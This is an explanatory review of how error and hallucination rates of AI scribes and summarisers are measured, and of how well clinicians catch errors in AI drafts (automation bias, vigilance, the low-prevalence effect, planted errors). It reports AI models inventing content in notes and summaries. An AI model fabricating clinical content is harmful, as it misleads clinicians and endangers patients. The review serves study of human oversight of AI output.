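Every figure in the table is correct. A vendor would presumably advertise the 1.5%, but the 30% is more useful to a doctor about to rely on a whole note. If the same 45 sentences fell in only ten notes, the 1.5% would stay the same and the 30% would drop to 10%. The last two figures depend on how the office searches, so another overlapping search could change both even if the notes stayed the same.

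### Summaries and extracted data

The software company Vectara publishes a leaderboard showing the percentage of summaries in which language models add information that the source document doesn't support. In March 2026, the rate was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). Vectara had by then moved to a larger and harder set of documents, so comparing these rates with those from the old version can't show whether models have improved.

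Medical research seems to be harder still. NeuronFeed's *New benchmark reveals AI models hallucinate in 45% of clinical trial summaries* describes a July 2026 test of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6. This test also counts by summary, but it uses different documents and a different way of judging, so the higher figure doesn't mean that clinical trials make a model four times as unreliable.

Reported percentages don't always match the stated sample size. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, 2026) reports on 80 summaries of software faults, of which about 12.3% included fabricated content and 47.9% lacked information. But 12.3% of 80 is 9.84, which isn't a whole number of summaries. A total of 73 would fit both percentages, so perhaps some summaries were left out of the count. The difference is small here, and missing information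 was about four times as common as fabrication with either total.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines how often five models recommend nonexistent software packages when writing code. This task has no source document, but the same arithmetic applies to extracted data. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five as a share of all packages named (5.02%), but the lowest as a share of all responses (2.15%). This is mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests, and a refusal counts as a response with no invented package.

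The same thing would happen with a system that fills in database fields. Suppose it leaves half the fields empty and invents values in 4% of the ones it fills. Its fabrication rate is 2% across all fields, but 4% among the values people can actually use. Both figures are worth publishing, along with the share of fields left empty, because otherwise a system could look reliable by extracting very little.

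The word "hallucination" also covers different errors in different studies. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% for four small, older models working from reports of operations to remove blood clots from the brain. Three quarters of the hallucinations named the wrong side or blood vessel. Many of these would be distortions rather than fabrications.

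### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewer. They took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates again under a more lenient instruction. Originally, the model was instructed to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible, and to reject when in doubt. In the second review, it was instructed to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. They kept the model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts the same.

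Under the original instruction, Claude Opus 5 accepted 9.3% of the candidates. Under the new one, it accepted 79.0%. No candidate moved the other way. The researchers also had GPT-5.5's separate verdicts from the main audit, so they could compare four ways of counting:

| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
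| GPT-5.5, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The figure of one note in three could therefore have been more than half if the researchers had used GPT-5.5 alone, or nearly every note with a different instruction. Fox and colleagues don't regard any of these figures as the true rate, because there is no independent answer key.

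The clinicians' blind checks suggest that the original instruction was stricter than an ordinary clinical reader. In one of the rejected candidates, the scribe recorded a teaching point about meningitis as though the clinician had seen a dangerous rash on the patient. The models did not count this as an error, but the independent clinician did.

The lenient count is also flawed, because it includes many errors that matter much less than an invented allergy and gives them the same weight. With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 accepted 88.5% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% for the original panel. The total is therefore of little use to someone worried about invented allergies.

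Across the whole audit, the panel accepted 32.2% of candidate dose or measurement errors, 24.6% of candidate fabrications and 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can settle most accusations of fabrication by searching the transcript. Confirming an omission requires a judgement about what the note should have contained, so a reviewer can nearly always find some defence of the note. Strict review therefore makes omissions look rarer relative to fabrications.

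This may explain much of the disagreement with earlier audits, in which human reviewers found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% here. Fox and colleagues also found that 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. The one earlier study that used this measure, in which physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes, found 18%.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study at the clinical documentation software company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) also found that the figure depended on the rules. When an AI judge flagged every claim that nobody had stated explicitly in the consultation, it flagged an average of 35.2% of the claims in 100 notes. After the researchers told the judge to allow reasonable medical inferences, gave it reference works on medical terms and had it look for support in every part of the consultation, the figure fell to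 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

Fox and colleagues got a lower count because they were strict about making accusations, whereas Augnito's first judge raised the count by being strict about the notes.

Vachhani and colleagues argue that the lower figure is the right one. If a patient with burning stomach pain has taken ibuprofen every day for six months, a note that lists a peptic ulcer as a working diagnosis is, in their view, good clinical reasoning even if the clinician never said the words. It may well be, and a judge that flagged every change of wording would be useless. But as with the calculated dates, a later reader can't tell that the software made the inference. It would be better to mark the diagnosis as the software's inference than to flag it as an invention or let it through unmarked. The 9.1% and 10.4% figures are also only averages, so they could be this close even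 if the judge and the annotators had flagged quite different claims.

### Comparing two published rates

Suppose one vendor advertises an error rate of 1.5% and another admits to 25%. A buyer can't tell which product is better without knowing what each percentage is a share of. The first may be the percentage of sentences that contain an error, and the second the percentage of notes. A buyer who knows the average number of sentences in a note can roughly convert one rate to the other, as above.

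The buyer should next establish which errors are counted. The count may include omissions, or only fabrications, or only mistakes that could change treatment. Fox and colleagues point to a vendor that advertises a score of 90.2% for capturing information but counts a gap as a defect only if it is major or critical, which a buyer can't tell from the score alone. The buyer should also ask for the exact instructions given to the reviewers, human or AI, and for evidence that they can find the errors being counted. AI judges, for instance, are much worse at noticing omissions than additions.

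The test material matters just as much. Difficult clips will produce a high rate, as in HALAS, and a test on clean written transcripts will miss any errors from speech recognition. The buyer needs to know whether the system had the patient's record, how the count treated refusals and empty fields, and which version the vendor tested. Chance can also produce a sizeable gap between products. In the instruction experiment, the 115 notes gave a range of 20.5% to 36.6% for the panel's rate, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten points.

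Most of these problems go away if the buyer runs both products on the same recordings and has the same reviewers check the results. The choice of instruction can still affect the ranking, so it makes sense to count under both a strict and a lenient one and see whether the ranking changes. It did for two of the audited scribes. Scribe C had the largest share of candidates accepted under the strict instruction, and Scribe B had the largest under the lenient one. Scribe A had the smallest share under both, but it had received written transcripts while the other two worked from audio.

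## How many errors do people catch when they review an AI draft?

Someone is usually supposed to review an AI draft before it becomes the record, so the number of errors left in the record depends on what share of them the reviewer catches. To measure that share, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know, and one way to get such drafts is to plant errors in them.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 online patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained an error. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four.

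Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to address urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

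*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to adequately correct each error, and that 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. That is seven to nine physicians per draft, so at least four others edited each faulty draft without properly fixing the error.

Biro's physicians could see the patient's message, and their training was enough to recognise a clot or ketoacidosis. But none of the four errors was clearly a fabrication, so the study doesn't measure how well people catch invented content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This suggests that people don't share the AI judges' particular difficulty in catching omissions.

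All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Real inboxes may also differ from the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

Reviewers can catch far more than one third of errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents found 80.0%. These reviewers only had to find errors, whereas Biro's physicians were answering patients. Some of the radiology errors, such as misspellings, could also be spotted from the text alone. The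 two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the instruction to look for errors.

Reviewers also did well against one fabrication that nobody had planted. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians each edited AI-drafted discharge notes for the same 50 emergency patients. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. But this was a single error, and the physicians had finished writing their own notes on those patients an hour before they edited the drafts. A doctor who signs a draft instead of writing a note doesn't get that preparation.

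### Why the amount of editing says little

Hospitals rarely know which errors a draft contains, but their software can count the words a physician changed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts from a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

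The 14.9% may include notes that physicians checked and saw no reason to change. The physicians rated 356 drafts for quality and had no concerns about 68% of them, and a careful reader would leave many of those alone. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts and omissions in 18%, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

The ratings can't prove that the physicians reviewed the notes well, either. The physicians rated their own visits, typically about four hours later, and any fabrication they missed counted as no concern. The word counts and the ratings also cover different sets of notes, so they don't show whether physicians corrected the errors they spotted.

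The number of words changed is a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer caught, because the size of an edit has little to do with the importance of the error. Removing an invented aspirin allergy from a 400-word note changes two or three words, less than 1% of the text. A physician who makes only that edit may have caught every error, while one who rewrites a third of the note for style may leave the allergy in. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the Davis pilot found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes with editing data.

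In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes drafted by AI scribes. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%, compared with 7.2% for language and style. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Clinicians therefore do correct facts, but the study couldn't identify the errors they left in, because the researchers sampled only notes with edits and compared drafts with final versions, not with recordings.

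People make many edits to facts for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, a review of childhood illness trials, researchers amended AI-extracted data for 43 of 76 publications, mainly to make descriptions consistent and to calculate values that the publications hadn't reported.

Surveys have the opposite problem, because they depend on what doctors notice and remember. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their documentation. 41% said they correct nearly all of their documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth or less. The 16% could be careless, or could have better software or simpler consultations.

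*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, compared a physician-written summary with an AI summary for each of 100 hospital stays, using edit counts and a blind judgement of the edited results. Residents had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing who or what had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

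Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also blind. In 52 of 200 comparisons they judged the physicians' version freer of invented or erroneous content, in 19 they preferred the AI version, and in 129 they saw no difference. Most of the differences were slight. The AI summaries, which had received less editing, therefore ended up with somewhat more errors. Nobody counted the errors before the editing, so the residents may have missed more errors in the AI text, or it may have contained more to begin with.

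### Did the reviewers hear the recording?

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe research for dentists, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes "from 63.6% to 7.8%". The paper doesn't say who the reviewers were or whether they had the audio.

The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it. Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one clinically significant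 error.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition draft | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced significant errors by 91%. They almost certainly listened to the recordings. Zhou and colleagues explain that transcriptionists mark passages that are unintelligible in the audio, which they couldn't do from the text alone.

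The physicians reduced the remaining 41 errors by about half. Zhou and colleagues say the physicians reviewed the text but don't mention them replaying the audio. The physicians had dictated the notes themselves, but half of the notes went unsigned for about a day or longer. Some reviews were clearly superficial. Sixteen signed notes still had the transcriptionist's "??\_\_??" where the physician was supposed to fill in a missing word, and in three cases the word was clinically significant.

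The difference between 49% and 91% recall can't be attributed to audio alone, because the transcriptionists worked first, presumably removing the easiest errors, and they checked text against speech professionally. They still missed some errors. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the signed note called for regular doses.

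An office that buys an AI scribe today usually has no transcriptionist, so its clinicians' review is closer to the last step of the 2016 process, which cut the share of affected notes from 14.7% to 7.8%. The full fall from 63.6% overstates what that review achieves, because it includes corrections a transcriptionist made while listening to the recording.

### Having the source and using it

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of showing reviewers the evidence. Participants judged AI-extracted details from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had matched the wrong answers to the correct ones in format and detail. One group saw the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's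 explanation of the answer.

The group given three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as the group given the full article, and did so faster. The group given explanations was also fast, but it accepted more answers and was less likely to detect the wrong ones. The model was instructed to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less. Still, the result suggests that reviewers may miss more errors when vendors replace the source with a fluent explanation of why the output is right.

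A reviewer who sees only three paragraphs of a source can't rule out support for a claim elsewhere in it. This experiment couldn't reveal that weakness because Irons and colleagues used only questions that all three articles answered, so for every false location there was a true one to find. A pure fabrication may have no true counterpart. The researchers suggest that complex answers may need the whole document.

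After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Links make checking quicker, but people have to click on them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who were thinking aloud for a researcher clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in an online experiment. People probably check more when someone is watching, though the studies also differed in other ways.

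Even people who listen to the source don't correct every error, especially in live captions, where the speaker keeps talking. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites earlier studies in which correcting captions removed 30–50% of the errors, and others that needed at least three untrained typists to remove about 30%. People tended to fix the errors that most disrupted comprehension, so a fluent fabrication may be among the last things they fix because it is easy to understand.

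### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. If the errors affected scores only in the three cases where they appeared, scores in those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

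A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again faulty in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a red, amber or green accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the gain could be small or substantial. Because the same physicians received both cues, the trial can't show whether the rating for each case caused the improvement.

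AI suggestions can sway radiologists even when the image is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

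Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested readers on brain scans where the AI falsely reported a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% after seeing the false finding. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times.

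In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer to AI more than they would to a colleague, which the experiments above don't show. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grader. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so anyone could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

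When the fair grade was 8, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 ended up 1.39 points away from the fair grade on average. Teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.59 points away, and the researchers estimated by regression that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. The teachers were readier to let the AI's harsh mark stand even though they rated its ability lower than the colleague's, so the result isn't simply a matter of trusting AI more. Many also left part of a colleague's error in place, so much of the problem is ordinary anchoring on the existing grade.

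The residents in the NYU study didn't know which summaries came from AI, so a label can't explain the result. William Small, who led the study, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". If that happened here, the polish of the text must have convinced the residents.

Judging advice is a different task from checking a transcript. A physician who receives a suggested diagnosis can reach their own diagnosis from the case and compare the two. Checking a transcript requires a record of the conversation, because no one, however experienced, can work out what a patient said by reasoning. Experience helped the readers of brain scans because they could check the machine's output against the scan.

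A transcript is often easier to check than a diagnosis if the reviewer has the recording, because a few seconds of clear audio usually settle whether someone said "aspirin", while a diagnosis can remain debatable even after careful thought. With transcripts, automation bias therefore probably acts earlier, by leading reviewers who trust the text not to play the recording at all. The 23-point drop in the diagnosis trial is thus a poor estimate for transcript review. Reviewers who listen to the recording should do better than the physicians in that trial, and reviewers who have only the text will probably do worse.

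## Does reviewers' attention decline, and what restores it?

Most experiments on reviewing AI drafts test people once, on a small batch. But someone who uses an ambient scribe reviews its notes every working day, and their checking can get worse in several ways. Detection can fall during a session (the vigilance decrement). People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested (the low-prevalence effect). Over weeks or months, people get used to a system and check its work less (habituation). A break may help with the vigilance decrement, but it doesn't address the low-prevalence effect because errors remain just as rare.

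### Within a session

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Norman Mackworth's clock experiments of 1948. People watched a pointer that moved in steady steps and had to report occasional double steps. After the first half hour, they missed more of these. Mackworth found a similar decline when people listened for sounds.

Signal detection theory offers two explanations. Suppose every sentence in a transcript gives the reviewer some feeling of doubt, and the reviewer reports it when the doubt passes a threshold. Correct sentences produce an average doubt of 0 and wrong ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′*. The threshold is also called the criterion. As the session goes on, the reviewer may raise the threshold, or wrong sentences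 may stop standing out so clearly:

| | Sensitivity | Threshold | Wrong sentences reported | Correct sentences reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Reviewer more reluctant to report | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Reviewer less able to tell the difference | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The reviewer ends up catching half the errors under either explanation, so only the false alarms in the last column can distinguish them. A reluctant reviewer could catch more errors by reporting more doubts, but one who can no longer tell errors from correct output would mostly raise false alarms.

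In 1963, two teams applied the theory and reached different conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured a fall in sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman later argued that sensitivity falls only when signals come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues then found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task.

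Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these losses might not be real, because people in vigilance experiments hardly ever raise false alarms. If sensitivity stays at 3 and the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3, detections fall from 69% to 50%, but false alarms fall only from 0.6% to 0.1%. An experiment with 100 correct items could easily record no false alarms at either threshold, so the drop in detections would look like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included some words for other creatures as near misses. When they compared the targets only with the near misses, sensitivity held steady and the threshold rose.

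Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that people sometimes look away or think about something else. When researchers reanalysed one large experiment to allow for such lapses, the lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

Someone who corrects live captions has to remember speech while new text keeps arriving, which is close to the conditions Parasuraman identified. A doctor who reviews one note between patients doesn't have to sustain attention for long. Even long sessions don't always produce a decline. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because they care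 about finding cancers.

### When errors are rare

Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

More accurate AI would still leave fewer errors in the record. At those rates, people checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 errors if 500 outputs were faulty and three if ten were. But reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in a test with many errors. In Biro's experiment, four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. Physicians might miss more than two thirds of faulty drafts where such drafts are less common.

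*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

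The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was there, and Caruso and colleagues think people learn from it to expect no target. Reviewers of AI notes seldom learn whether they missed an error, so their thresholds may rise less than in those experiments.

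Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different cause. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding prevalence hardly improved the models' predictions.

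Dewis and colleagues still expect prevalence to have some direct effect, and their results are good reason for caution about blaming the misses on mind wandering. Mind wandering made people slower to answer that there was no T and more likely to report one that wasn't there, while rarity had the opposite effects. The group with rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only on displays that contained a T, even though nobody could know in advance which displays would. Perhaps finding a T made people feel they had been concentrating. If mind wandering does cause many of the misses, shorter sessions should help with rare errors too.

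### Over weeks and months

Habituation is harder to measure because the AI system and the work also change over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing software. The data covered 207 days and 11,429 reviews. On average, reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. About half of them approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

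This could be habituation, but Yu and colleagues had no data on how many defects got through, and the agents' code may have improved. Approval of human-written code showed no similar trend, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the agents having improved for everyone. Still, a reviewer who has learned which of an agent's oddities are harmless can approve more code without checking it less carefully.

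The reviewers' comments showed no obvious sign of declining attention. They stayed about the same length, and four measures of their vocabulary and content showed no decline. Reviewers' later comments did differ in overall meaning from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict. But projects move on to new problems, so reviewers would have had different things to say even if they had stayed just as careful.

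*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* compares clinicians' editing in a European health system during the first two months of use with their editing after that. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first two months and 84.5 seconds later, while the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. Clinicians evidently didn't start signing more notes unedited over time. They may still have become worse at spotting errors, since the amount of editing is a poor measure of that, or they may have settled into bad habits within the first few days.

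### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on automation may also lose the skill they need to check it. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues as the closest medical evidence they found. After several centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

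Airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Among 126 pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Under American rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Licensed nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

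Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show how a better automated checker can lead an organization to catch fewer errors when the checker fails, because the employer has less reason to pay for people to practice checking. In their example, an organization with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, and no one has measured them in a real organization.

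Deciphering indistinct speech, reading old handwriting and writing clinical notes all take practice, so people who stop doing them may get worse at them, though hardly anyone will lose the ability to hear "aspirin" on a clear recording. A clinician who no longer has to write the note may also pay less attention to details during the visit and remember less to check the draft against. This is speculation, but it would be a serious problem for products that delete the audio and rely on the clinician's memory.

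### Breaks, feedback and second readers

Breaks are a good remedy for the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated the decline. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Urging people to be more attentive had no effect in Mackworth's work, but Kunar and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the task, which clinicians presumably already know.

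Feedback has mixed effects. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced the vigilance decrement, but constant feedback seems to make the low-prevalence effect worse. The content of the feedback probably matters. Being told "you missed this" should make a reviewer more suspicious, while a long run of "correct, nothing there" should make them less suspicious.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. They fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, 18 of 35 in the second. Everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. People's confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught a defect, since they rated it 4 or 5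 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed one.

Visible failures seem to make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are tiny, and overall people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Kunar and colleagues tested false feedback on volunteers who looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, some volunteers read that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, while most people miss 20%. They went on to miss fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When another experiment added false feedback about false alarms, misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose.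 An employer would also have trouble keeping up such a deception.

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% get past both, but if the second reader misses 70% of the errors the first missed, 21% do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that when one searcher in Wolfe's experiments missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, which seems closer to the second case. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this evidence, however, and Kunar and colleagues list Wolfe's work among the studies in which double reading helped.

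Two people who read an AI note without the recording are likely to miss the same fabrications, so one reader with the audio would be more useful than both.

### Planted errors

A planted error is one that someone inserts on purpose to measure or sustain reviewers' attention. Many countries require a similar method, called threat image projection, in airport baggage screening. The software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it sees a message that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

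Some evidence suggests that this improves detection as well as measuring it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research in which detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outside researchers can't tell which settings work best.

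Becker and colleagues ran four experiments with students and simple shapes. In one, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In a separate block, they did the same task with 50 extra displays added, and after each extra display a red circle marked any T. Some students got the extra displays in one batch halfway through, and half of these contained a T. Other students got them scattered through the block, and all of these contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the regular displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed rare.

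The researchers then had 160 students look for either a T or an O and varied which letters they planted. Students got better at finding a letter only if it was among the planted targets, and improved most when all the planted targets were that letter.

Eye tracking of 32 more students suggests why. The planted targets tended to draw their eyes, early in each search, to shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter. But the students did not inspect significantly more of the display before deciding that it contained no target.

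In the last experiment, 81 students searched for two letters, one again planted four times as often as the other, and only some students received feedback. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Students improved at finding the frequently planted letter even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues think planting works mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because a planted error can't change the expectations of a person who misses it and never finds out.

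Planted errors may not have to match the real ones exactly. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for any tool and got better at finding a rare tool when another tool appeared often. But frequent water bottles did not help people find a rare gun. These experiments didn't test reviewers' work on AI output, but by analogy, planted misspellings would do little to help reviewers find invented symptoms, while a planted allergy might help them find other invented medical facts.

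Planting enough errors could also take a lot of work. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the scattered targets raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. An office with 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them containing fabrications, would have to add about 300 faulty ones to reach 25%. Fewer may be enough, since students got slightly better at finding one letter that was planted only ten times, compared with 15 real appearances.

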